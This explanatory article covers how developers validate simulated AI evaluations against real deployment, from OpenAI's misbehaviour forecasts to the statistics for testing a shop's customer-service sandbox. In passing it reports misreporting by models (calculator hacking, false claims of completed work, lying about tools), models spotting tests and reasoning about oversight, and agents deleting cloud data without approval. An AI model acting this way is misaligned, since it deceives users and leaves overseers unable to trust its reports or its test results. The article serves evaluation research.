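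The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average, because the score gives more weight to common behaviours. A twofold error counts ten times as much for a behaviour that is ten times as common. Leaving out one category, fabricated facts, would have given the simulation the better average, so the hypothesis's failure is weak evidence that the simulation is worse.

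Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation had the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only three of the other nine. But choosing those 11 categories guarantees that the previous rates are wrong by at least that factor. A developer also doesn't know before release which rates will change.

The simulation did better against challenging prompts, with better scores in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The researchers do not treat this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the challenging-prompts forecasts after seeing the outcomes. That correction and a second one, to GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts, both made the simulation look worse than it had in the April registration.

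The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that their automated search of simulated replies would have discovered it before that release. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A developer who trusted the forecast would have expected the problem to nearly disappear, but its rate tripled.

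### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because users send the new model different messages, or because the simulation runs the model differently from the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also simulated GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. The total error is then a product of two ratios:

observed / forecast = (observed / same-model simulation) × (same-model simulation / forecast).

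The first ratio measures environment fidelity, since the conversations and the model are the same and only the way of running it differs. The second measures the effect of the change in conversations. If the forecast is 10, the same-model simulation gives 15 and the observed rate is 30, the environment accounts for a factor of 2 and the conversations for a factor of 1.5. If the observed rate were 10 instead, the two errors would cancel and the forecast would be exactly right.

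For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for at least a factor of eight in the error on calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues mainly blame their own software, which did not run the model the way the product did, and say they have since fixed this.

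A catalogue of user statistics would not have revealed that error, because the users' messages were real. A same-model simulation can reveal it, and developers can run one before a release on the model they have already deployed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for its next series of models, reports such a simulation for GPT-5.5. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content, which is mostly consistent with sampling noise, and a factor of 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, where several errors were too large to be noise.

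The change in conversations may have mattered little because successive GPT-5 models are so similar. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the forecasts would stay accurate after a large change in what a model can do. Users given new tools, for example, might make requests that do not appear in the old conversations.

The rate of misbehaviour changes even within a single deployment, so a test has no fixed rate to predict. For the median category, the rate varied more between weeks of one deployment than between one deployment and the next. The most changeable categories varied more between deployments. OpenAI also altered its models' standing instructions during these periods, so users did not cause all of the variation. The researchers had drawn conversations from a long period to average out seasonal effects, but now think the most recent ones might give better forecasts.

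For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that series, OpenAI instead simulated both the old and the new model on the same GPT-5.5 conversations and compared the two simulated rates, so that errors affecting both models equally would cancel. It forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40 per cent, from 0.05 to 0.07 per cent of replies, and that false claims of completed work would fall by about 30 per cent. OpenAI tested each category at the 10 per cent significance level without correcting for the number of tests, so up to one in ten unchanged categories could appear to have changed.

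According to the same report, the final step failed for GPT-5.5. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts because it had since changed the simulation too much for the rates to be comparable.

### Real conversations rarely look like tests

Deployment Simulation also greatly reduces the signs that a model is in a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own behaviour and asked it whether each came from real use or an evaluation. They also searched its reasoning for explicit mentions of an alignment test and for any thoughts about graders or oversight.

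| Transcripts | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| Four tests of ability | 98.89–100% | 0% | 0.84–29.06% |

The model usually recognised traditional tests from obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Real conversations that it mistook for tests often involved schoolwork or users trying out the model.

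The rates for real and simulated conversations are similar partly because everything before the last reply is real. The similar rates also don't rule out that a better judge could tell the two apart. In this check, GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations, but before a release the new model has to continue an older model's.

### Agents and simulated tools

An agent's session is harder to replay than a chatbot's because one turn can include hundreds of tool calls. The files and services the agent used may have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage that the forecast is meant to prevent.

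Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model make up the tools' responses. They gave this tool simulator four aids:

- The original session, so that a repeated tool call gets the same result, including any failure.
- A copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can run commands.
- A database of tool calls and responses from other sessions.
- Read-only access to network services.

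They tested the simulator on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees. GPT-5.4 was given the beginning of a session with a real and a simulated ending, and had to pick the real one. The realism win rate, the share of times it picked the simulated ending, rose from 11.6 per cent when the simulator had none of the aids to 49.5 per cent when it had all four.

That figure probably makes the simulator look slightly better than it is. The researchers had used AI agents to revise the simulator's instructions over eight rounds to raise its win rate against this judge, although they also strengthened the judge's instructions. OpenAI reports win rates of 42 and 42.6 per cent with newer models writing the endings and GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge. The original session also helps less when the new model takes a different path, which is when a forecast from old behaviour is least reliable.

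One forecast about agents has been roughly checked against actual use. OpenAI's simulation indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5 in employees' coding sessions. OpenAI then saw increases of similar size in internal use. But some of the sessions replayed in the simulation came from a nearly finished version of GPT-5.6 Sol, an advantage that a forecast based only on the old model would lack.

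OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a larger comparison, in which GPT-5.6 Sol and the new GPT-6 Astra continued the same 54,218 coding tasks. Sol received 73 flags for seriously misaligned actions and Astra 34, a reduction of 53 per cent. Because there were so few flags, the 95 per cent interval for the reduction is wide, from about 30 to 70 per cent if the two counts are treated as independent.

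Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of the simulated sessions, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original sessions, which came from several models. Astra may have noticed flaws in the simulation, or it may mention tests more often everywhere. Its rate in real use would show which. OpenAI considers the win rate more informative. It also found that reasoning about grading or monitoring was almost equally common in real and simulated sessions. When OpenAI left out tasks in which either model showed awareness of a test, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags. This makes awareness a less likely explanation for the improvement, though a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

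### Forecasting from public conversations

Outside researchers do not have OpenAI's private conversations. To see whether public ones could replace them, Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the collection of volunteered chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would have the lower rate of a given misbehaviour, they were right 63.9 per cent of the time.

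*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with the rates in real use, and 95 per cent of them were within a factor of about 11. They were accurate enough to distinguish common failures from rare ones, but not to predict a modest change between models. The test with WildChat did reveal calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to that in deployment, although the original conversations predate the behaviour by more than a year.

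The forecasts were worst for six categories related to agents' work, such as lying about tools. Sheahan and Carroll report that raw errors there were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. A few extreme misses can dominate an average of ratios, and the average error across all misalignment categories in the same post is only 3.6 times. Still, the WildChat sample easily explains the weakness, because about two thirds of its conversations had no more than two user messages and 3 per cent contained only a greeting.

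Outsiders usually cannot see a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error on misalignment categories only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, because a grader who sees only a confident answer cannot tell whether the model was uncertain.

Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to flag anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, the tool for creating artificial test scenarios, and their rankings on Petri and WildChat had a correlation of 0.97. This is surprising because Petri is designed to find rare, serious misconduct, while WildChat contains mostly everyday chat. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that Petri's overall score may largely reflect ordinary failures such as made-up facts. Agreement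 between two tests does not show that either one predicts behaviour in deployment, and Sheahan and Carroll had no deployment data from the other companies.

### Failures too rare to appear

A simulation of this kind can find only failures that occur in its sample. If a failure has a rate of one in ten million, the chance that it appears at least once in a million simulated conversations is

1 − (1 − 10<sup>−7</sup>)<sup>1,000,000</sup> ≈ 1 − e<sup>−0.1</sup> ≈ 0.095,

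or about 10 per cent. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would take about 30 million conversations. Yet a product with a billion conversations would have about 100 such failures.

OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at one failure in 200,000 messages. A failure at that rate has only a 63 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of 200,000 messages, and one occurrence is too few to estimate a rate. Williams and colleagues used a stricter standard when they searched GPT-5.4's real conversations for new types of misbehaviour, assuming they would reliably notice a type only if it occurred at least ten times. With 700,000 conversations, they could rule out only new types with a rate above about 2.9 per 100,000, and they found none.

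They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for it. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 mentions a particular drug, and a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one in 1,000 of those conversations and in no others. The overall rate is one in ten million. Simulating 10,000 conversations that mention the drug would produce about ten failures, and dividing their rate by 10,000 would give the overall rate. But the developer must already suspect that the drug matters. If the failure depends on a new ability that no old conversation calls on, a larger sample of old conversations will not help.

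### Lights that were still on

In a test with physical consequences, a real failure can follow a simulated pass because the simulator leaves out the time an action takes. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, paired a smart-home simulator with a real home and sent the same commands to both. A camera recorded what the lights actually did, after first proving in each session that it could tell on from off. The researchers measure the false clearance risk,

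P(failure in reality | pass in simulation).

The simulator passed all 240 trials with a fixed list of commands, and all 32 with an AI agent choosing the actions. The real home gave different answers depending on what the researchers checked:

| What should have been true | Failures in 240 fixed trials | Failures in 32 agent trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The immediate report of completion was right | 240 | 32 |
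| The software reported the right state at the chosen moment | 20 | 4 |
| The camera saw the right state at the chosen moment | 42 | 12 |
| The light ended in the right state | 0 | 0 |

The chosen moment was often a fraction of a second after the command, and every failure the camera detected happened while a light was being switched off. The delay is harmless for a reading lamp, but it would matter more if an agent switched off a heater, checked it at once and based its next action on the result. A single success score would not show the difference, since the same trials have a failure rate of 0, 17.5 or 100 per cent depending on the check.

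Zhan and colleagues then tried to predict which passes would fail. They grouped earlier trials by what was checked, whether the light was going on or off, and which devices were involved. For each group with k failures in n passes, they estimated the risk as (k + ½)/(n + 1). They applied these estimates unchanged to a new arrangement, in which opening a door triggered a lamp. For this arrangement, the passes came from the home's real control software running virtual devices, not from the simulator.

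The table gives the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 for a success). Lower scores are better.

| Prediction | First 3 sessions, 36 trials | Next 8 sessions, 96 trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A risk of 1% for every pass | 0.191 | 0.317 |
| One rate for each arrangement and moment of checking | 0.162 | 0.200 |
| Measured delays for each device and action | 0.164 | 0.034 |
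| SimVerity | 0.111 | 0.088 |

SimVerity beat the single rate in all 11 sessions, so what the researchers learned from some devices helped them predict failures with others. But the simple table of measured delays beat SimVerity in seven of the last eight sessions, when the researchers controlled the daylight with curtains. Those eight sessions took place in one home on one day, and six of them had identical outcomes in all 12 trials, so they provide much less evidence than sessions in eight separate homes would.

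Adding a second simulator did not help. The two simulators gave the same pass-or-fail result on every case that both could evaluate, and both gave passes to trials that failed physically. The second simulator's only effect was to exclude the shortest delays, which its clock could not represent.

The researchers also ran 200 trials at two other sites and found no false reports of the lights' state, although neither site's camera was fast enough to check the light itself within the first second. The equipment there reported a change only after the device had confirmed it. How a device reports its state therefore seems to matter more than which building it is in, and a catalogue for such agents would need to include the delay between a tool's report and the actual effect.

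### Correlation across robots

Robotics researchers usually run several robot control programs both in a simulator and in reality, then calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores. Zhan and colleagues cite such studies from 2020 onwards but distinguish their own work from them, because a high correlation does not show whether a particular program that passes in the simulator will also pass in reality.

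Simulated results can also correlate highly with real ones and still lead to the wrong choice. Suppose three programs succeed in 90, 88 and 20 per cent of simulated trials, and in 60, 70 and 10 per cent of real ones. The correlation is 0.98, mostly because the third program does much worse than the others in both settings. Yet the first program ranks highest in simulation while the second does best in real trials, and the simulator overstates the first program's success rate by 30 percentage points.

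A more realistic simulator also isn't necessarily more useful. A 2023 study by Truong and colleagues reported that lower-fidelity simulation led to better real-world transfer in robot navigation. More recent work scores robots inside world models, neural networks that learn to predict what happens after each action. A 2026 proposal for deciding when to trust such models reserves its highest level for those whose evaluations have been confirmed in the real world. Zhan and colleagues report that this level is unimplemented for lack of real-world data.

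For language models, the closest equivalent is another result from Sheahan and Carroll. Within each category of misbehaviour, they ranked the five OpenAI models twice, by their rates on WildChat and by their rates in real use. The average rank correlation over 18 categories was 0.57. That is clearly better than chance, but a developer using the WildChat rates to choose between two similar models would still often pick the wrong one.

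## How would one validate a sandbox against such a catalogue?

No one has published a validation of this kind from start to finish. The procedure below is a construction, assembled from methods that researchers have used separately on market simulators, simulated users and release forecasts:

1. Name the claim that must transfer.
2. Choose statistics that have a reason to affect it.
3. Measure the noise floor between samples of deployment data.
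4. Fix a tolerance for each statistic in advance.
5. Compare single, conditional and joint statistics, with the same agent on both sides.
6. Check some statistics that the sandbox's builders have not seen.
7. Change the agent, and compare the effect in the sandbox with the effect in a randomised live trial.
8. Record forecasts and check them after release.
9. Set a date on which the validation expires.

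The furniture shop is again the example, and all figures are invented. Its current agent too often refunds customers who claim, after the 30-day return period, that their goods arrived broken. The engineers have written a new version that asks for a photograph first, and they want to know whether the sandbox can measure the improvement.

### From a claim to a tolerance

The claim is that the new agent changes the rate of wrongful refunds by the same amount in the sandbox as in deployment, to within one percentage point. It covers the direction and size of the change, so the rates themselves may differ between the two. Using the sandbox to choose between suppliers would need a separate validation.

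In old cases, nearly all wrongful refunds occur in late damage claims, so the statistics that describe those claims come first. It is less clear whether politeness belongs on the list. To check, the engineers can delete "please" and "thanks" from 500 simulated conversations and rerun the agent's decisions. If the decisions hardly change, they can leave politeness off the list, even if the simulated politeness is unrealistic.

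To estimate the noise floor, the engineers compare 5,000 real sessions from each of six consecutive months. Late damage claims make up about 10 per cent of sessions, and that share differs by at most 0.9 percentage points between neighbouring months.

The tolerance depends on how the shop will use the result. In a small pilot, the current agent wrongly refunded 30 per cent of late damage claims and the new one 10 per cent. Each percentage point of error in the share of such claims therefore shifts the estimated improvement by 0.2 points. A tolerance of ±2 points limits the resulting error in the estimate to at most 0.4 points and leaves room for other errors. If the tolerance had been below the noise floor, the shop would have needed more data or a less ambitious claim.

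### Why ordinary significance tests mislead

An obvious way to compare the two sets of sessions is the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap D between two cumulative distributions. With n sessions per side, the test rejects the hypothesis of identical distributions at the 5 per cent level if

D > 1.36 × √(2/n).

With 30 sessions per side, the threshold is about 0.35, so a sandbox whose distribution differs from the deployment distribution by as much as 30 percentage points would still pass. With a million per side, the threshold is about 0.002, and a sandbox would fail over a difference too small to matter. A developer who wants a pass therefore has a reason to collect less data.

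Equivalence testing swaps the hypotheses. As *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) sets out, the researcher fixes a margin δ before the experiment and starts from the assumption that the true difference Δ is too large:

H<sub>0</sub>: |Δ| ≥ δ, against H<sub>1</sub>: |Δ| < δ.

The researcher then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out differences of −δ or lower and the other to rule out +δ or higher. Both tests reject at the 5 per cent level exactly when the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for Δ lies inside the margin. They need no correction for double testing because, as *Multiple testing* (2026) explains, the true difference cannot be both too low and too high.

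Suppose 20.0 per cent of 5,000 real sessions and 20.6 per cent of 5,000 sandbox sessions contain a damage claim, and the tolerance is ±3 points. The 90 per cent interval for the gap runs from −0.7 to 1.9 points, which is within the tolerance, so the sandbox passes. With 30 sessions per side, the interval would be about ±17 points around the gap, and the sandbox would fail for lack of evidence. With a million sessions per side, it would be only ±0.09 points around the gap, and the sandbox would pass even though an ordinary test for any difference would reject it.

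*Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026) already uses this criterion for factory simulations. A model counts as valid only if the 90 per cent interval for every target lies within a set margin of a reference model, which is ±5 per cent for throughput and machine use and ±15 per cent for contents and waiting times. The researchers calibrated the test so that a correct model would pass at least 95 per cent of the time. Without that step, an equivalence test can reject good simulators only because the samples are small.

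Ordinary equivalence testing assumes that nobody adjusts the margin after seeing the results. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) describes methods for margins chosen after that point.

### Single, conditional and joint statistics

The engineers now run the current agent through 5,000 sandbox sessions. Gaps and tolerances are in percentage points.

| Statistic | Largest gap between months | Tolerance | Deployment | Sandbox | 90% interval for the gap | Result |
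| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Damage claims | 1.3 | ±3 | 20.0% | 20.6% | −0.7 to 1.9 | Pass |
| Orders over 30 days old | 1.5 | ±3 | 25.0% | 24.5% | −1.9 to 0.9 | Pass |
| Orders over 30 days old, among damage claims | 3.5 | ±8 | 50.0% | 25.0% | −28.4 to −21.6 | Fail |
| Late damage claims, among all sessions | 0.9 | ±2 | 10.0% | 5.1% | −5.7 to −4.0 | Fail |

Whoever wrote the briefs chose damage and order age independently. Real customers often mention damage only after the agent has refused a late return. Because the sandbox has half as many late damage claims as it should, it would show only about half of the new agent's benefit. The engineers rewrite the briefs, taking the order ages from real damage claims, and both failed comparisons pass.

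A colleague has withheld two further statistics from the engineers. The share of refused customers who ask again is 38 per cent in deployment and 34 per cent in the sandbox, which passes with a tolerance of ±10 points. But 3 per cent of real order look-ups return incomplete data, and none do in the sandbox. The engineers can fix this too. Once they do, a match on that statistic is no longer independent evidence, so the colleague has to pick a new one for the next round.

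### Twenty statistics at once

A full catalogue might have 20 statistics. If a perfect sandbox faced 20 independent significance tests at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.64.

The simplest correction divides the level by the number of tests, which here gives 0.25 per cent per test. It removes most false alarms but makes real faults easier to miss.

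Equivalence tests have the opposite problem. If the shop accepts the sandbox only when all 20 statistics pass, a sandbox with any statistic outside its tolerance has at most a 5 per cent chance of acceptance, even without a correction for multiple testing. But a good sandbox that passes each test 95 per cent of the time would pass all 20 only 36 per cent of the time. To raise that to 95 per cent, each test would need a pass rate of 99.7 per cent, which would require larger samples or wider tolerances. Correlation between the statistics usually raises the 36 per cent and lowers the 99.7 per cent. Still, including a statistic with no bearing on the claim makes a good sandbox more likely to fail and gives the shop no useful information.

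### A randomised live trial

So far the engineers have compared how customers behave with the current agent. To see how customers respond to a change, the shop runs an A/B test, assigning incoming customers at random to the current or the new agent, and staff check every refund. Market modellers likewise test responses to a change by injecting an order.

| | Current agent | New agent | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
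| Live trial, 5,000 sessions per version | 3.0% | 1.8% | −1.2 points |
| Sandbox, 20,000 sessions per version | 3.1% | 1.0% | −2.1 points |

The new agent reduces wrongful refunds in live use, as it did in the sandbox, with a 95 per cent interval for the live change from −1.8 to −0.6 points. The sandbox overstates the improvement by 0.9 points, but the 90 per cent interval runs from 0.35 to 1.45, so the error may exceed the one-point tolerance. Transcripts suggest that the sandbox overstates the improvement because simulated customers with an unbroken lamp drop the claim when the agent asks for a photograph, while some real customers send a picture of a different lamp.

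Failing the test does not prove that the true gap exceeds one point, because with this many sessions even a perfect sandbox would fail about one time in five. Most of the uncertainty comes from the live trial, so running more simulations would barely reduce it.

Passing would not have been enough either, as Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, point out. If the real effect is small, a simulator that always predicts no change will pass. This happens whenever

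|b| + 1.645 × SE < δ,

where b is the effect measured on people and SE its standard error. For the shop the left side is 1.2 + 0.5 = 1.7 points. A sandbox that always predicted no change would fail at a tolerance of one point but pass at two.

Shao and colleagues applied this check to GPT-4's predictions for 156 comparisons from survey experiments. GPT-4 passed an equivalence test on 58, but a constant prediction of zero would have passed 42 of the same 58. The 16 that only GPT-4 passed are better evidence, because a simulator with GPT-4's noise and no real response to the treatment would be expected to pass just 1.6 comparisons that the constant prediction failed. If the researchers had chosen each margin after seeing the predictions, the same unresponsive simulator would have beaten the constant prediction at some margin in about 49 comparisons, which is a strong practical reason to fix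 tolerances first.

A match on one outcome is also weak evidence of a match on another. In a second experiment, a message about climate norms had almost no effect on what people intended to do, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 reproduced that result. But its simulated respondents changed their beliefs about those norms only a fifth as much as people did.

### Simulated customers who change identity

Random assignment ensures that both versions of an agent meet similar real customers. According to Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, giving two simulated customers the same brief does not ensure that they are similar, because a language model fills in whatever the brief leaves out using cues from the conversation. A customer described only as a 30-year-old man may become a serious athlete when a health-coaching agent talks in technical terms, and someone less active when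 another agent keeps things general. Part of the apparent difference between the agents then comes from differences between the customers.

Lin and colleagues detect this by asking simulated users about traits that the agent could not have changed, such as race or political party, and comparing the answers between versions. The shop could ask each simulated customer whether they had complained to it before. If 20 per cent say yes after meeting the current agent and 35 per cent after meeting the new one, the two agents have not faced the same population. The shop can correct this by writing the missing facts into the brief. In the researchers' experiments, details relevant to the task usually reduced the drift, but general ones such as income and education sometimes increased it.

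### What companies have found

Several companies have compared simulations with live trials, though seldom on exactly the same change. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) simulated customers for an agent that handles card deliveries at the digital bank Nubank. The simulated customers were plainly unrealistic. Customers wrote 50 words or fewer in total in 89 per cent of real conversations, but in only 22 per cent of simulated ones. Yet the simulation ranked four deployed versions of the agent correctly except for swapping the middle two. This is only mildly encouraging, because a random ordering would do at least as well one time in six.

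Two live trials at Nubank then showed large gains, including a rise of 8.8 percentage points in the share of customers who needed no human help. Neither trial tested a prediction from the simulation. The first compared a new agent with an older product, but the simulation had compared versions of the new agent with one another. The second measured self-service, but the simulation had measured four kinds of error. Only candidates that did well in simulation were eligible for live testing, so the trials also cannot show how many good candidates the simulation rejected.

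At Amazon, Hut and Masoero (2026) simulated 67 past marketing trials with 1,000 artificial customers each (*Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*). The simulation got the direction of the effect right 70 per cent of the time. Always guessing "positive" would score 57 per cent, and a repeat of the real trial would agree with the original only 69 per cent of the time. The simulated effects were also much too large. Adjusting the simulator to customers' behaviour before each trial cut the squared error about 77-fold on 16 of the trials.

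Simulations can also understate an effect. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, found that raw model outputs recovered only 39 per cent of the human effect in an archive of headline experiments. Calibration on human data removed the shortfall. But the correction is valid for a new change only if the relation between simulated and human responses stays the same, and Persson and colleagues stress that nobody can verify this without human results for that change.

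*UserArena* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to what the shop needs. It compares the same pair of recommendation policies in several shopping simulators and in a live trial on a large Asian platform. The paper's own simulator best reproduced the live effect, but with only one pair of policies, a simulator could come close by luck. Past changes can supply more cases, but promotions, price changes or a changed product range can obscure the effect being tested. *SimGym* (2026) excludes pairs of storefront versions where these factors would dominate the difference in how often shoppers add items to their carts. Running both versions at once on randomly assigned customers avoids most of this problem.

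### Forecasts and an expiry date

The shop's live trial found 57 per cent of the improvement seen in the sandbox. The engineers could multiply later sandbox estimates by 0.57, but one trial does not establish that the ratio holds for other changes. They therefore record a forecast before each release and check it afterwards. If the sandbox gets the direction right for five of the next six changes, that is still weak evidence, because coin flips would do at least that well 11 per cent of the time. The engineers should also compare the sandbox's forecasts with a forecast of no change, since OpenAI's simulation did not, on average, predict better than the previous model's rates.

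The validation also needs an end date. Suppose late damage claims rise from 10 to 13 per cent of sessions in January, when people return Christmas presents. The gap now exceeds the two-point tolerance, though the sandbox hasn't changed. The shop might let each validation expire after three months, or sooner if the model, the tools or the returns policy changes. Comparing the statistics again each month takes little work. A new live trial is worth running when the engineers plan a different kind of change, such as letting the agent offer discounts.

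Updating the sandbox may also make old and new scores incomparable. Zhu and colleagues recommend bridge runs, in which a few agents go through both versions. If three agents have failure rates of 2, 5 and 9 per cent in the old version and 3, 6 and 10 per cent in the new one, the shop can treat the scores as one linked series. If the new rates are 6, 5 and 12 per cent, the order has changed and the two versions need separate records.

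### Does realism make systems harder to compare?

A realistic sandbox may be worse for comparing suppliers. If order look-ups time out at random, one agent may get 20 time-outs and another 35, and part of the difference in their scores will be luck. Copying the shop's own harness also distorts the comparison. Engineers tuned it for the current model, so a rival model's score would partly measure how well it works with software built for another model.

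Zhu and colleagues reply that a fair comparison needs matched conditions but not identical sessions. They consider WebArena, a test with self-hosted websites, both realistic and reproducible. BrowseComp-Plus replaces live web search with a fixed collection of documents. The shop could tie each fault to an order instead of a time, so that the first look-up of order 8841 fails no matter which agent makes it.

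Some conflict remains, because a fixed set of faults cannot include next month's new ones. Zhu and colleagues treat controlled and live evaluations as complementary, and would report the conditions with each result. But removing the faults would not make the comparison fairer in a way that helps the shop, because an agent that handles time-outs badly could then rank first in the sandbox and perform worst with real customers.

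### Faulty tasks and faulty graders

A sandbox can match every statistic in the catalogue and still give the wrong answer because its tasks or its grader are bad. An agent that refused every request would make no wrongful refunds, so the shop must also count wrongful refusals. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an audit in which an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of tau-bench's airline tasks. A program that grades a question about the capital of France by looking for the word "Paris" will accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" every time.

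Caban combines such problems in a model with three layers:

V<sub>total</sub> ≤ V<sub>1</sub> × V<sub>2</sub> × V<sub>3</sub>.

V<sub>1</sub> measures how well the tasks represent what the test is meant to measure. V<sub>2</sub> measures how closely results with simulated users agree with results with real users, and V<sub>3</sub> measures how well the grader agrees with an independent reference. If these values are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75, the overall value is at most their product, 0.42, even though no single layer looks very poor.

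Caban presents the formula as a conceptual bound, not a theorem, and the formula assumes that the layers fail independently. Suppose each value is the share of tasks with no fault at that layer, and all three are 80 per cent. If the faults are independent, 51 per cent of tasks are sound throughout. If the same tasks are faulty at every layer, 80 per cent are sound, which is well above the bound. If no task is faulty at more than one layer, only 40 per cent are sound. On this reading, the only upper limit that always holds is the lowest of the three values. Caban does discuss one kind of dependence, in which models from a single provider share biases at every layer, but only as a reason why the true total may be lower than the estimate.

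The inputs are also unreliable, so the model works better as a checklist than as a formula. For speakers of Standard American English on tau-bench's retail tasks, Caban uses 0.62 for the first layer and 0.88 for the second, but the 0.62 comes from the do-nothing agent's results on the airline tasks. The third value is undefined because Caban's measure needs two raters who could disagree, and tau-bench's grader is a fixed rule. Caban therefore calculates no total for tau-bench.

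The shop can check each layer separately. It can run a do-nothing agent through the sandbox, and have staff regrade 200 sessions without seeing the grading program's verdicts. If staff overturn ten verdicts, the program is wrong about 5 per cent of the time, which is more than the rate of wrongful refunds. Grading might explain part of the 0.9-point gap in the live trial, since staff judged the real refunds and a program judged the simulated ones.
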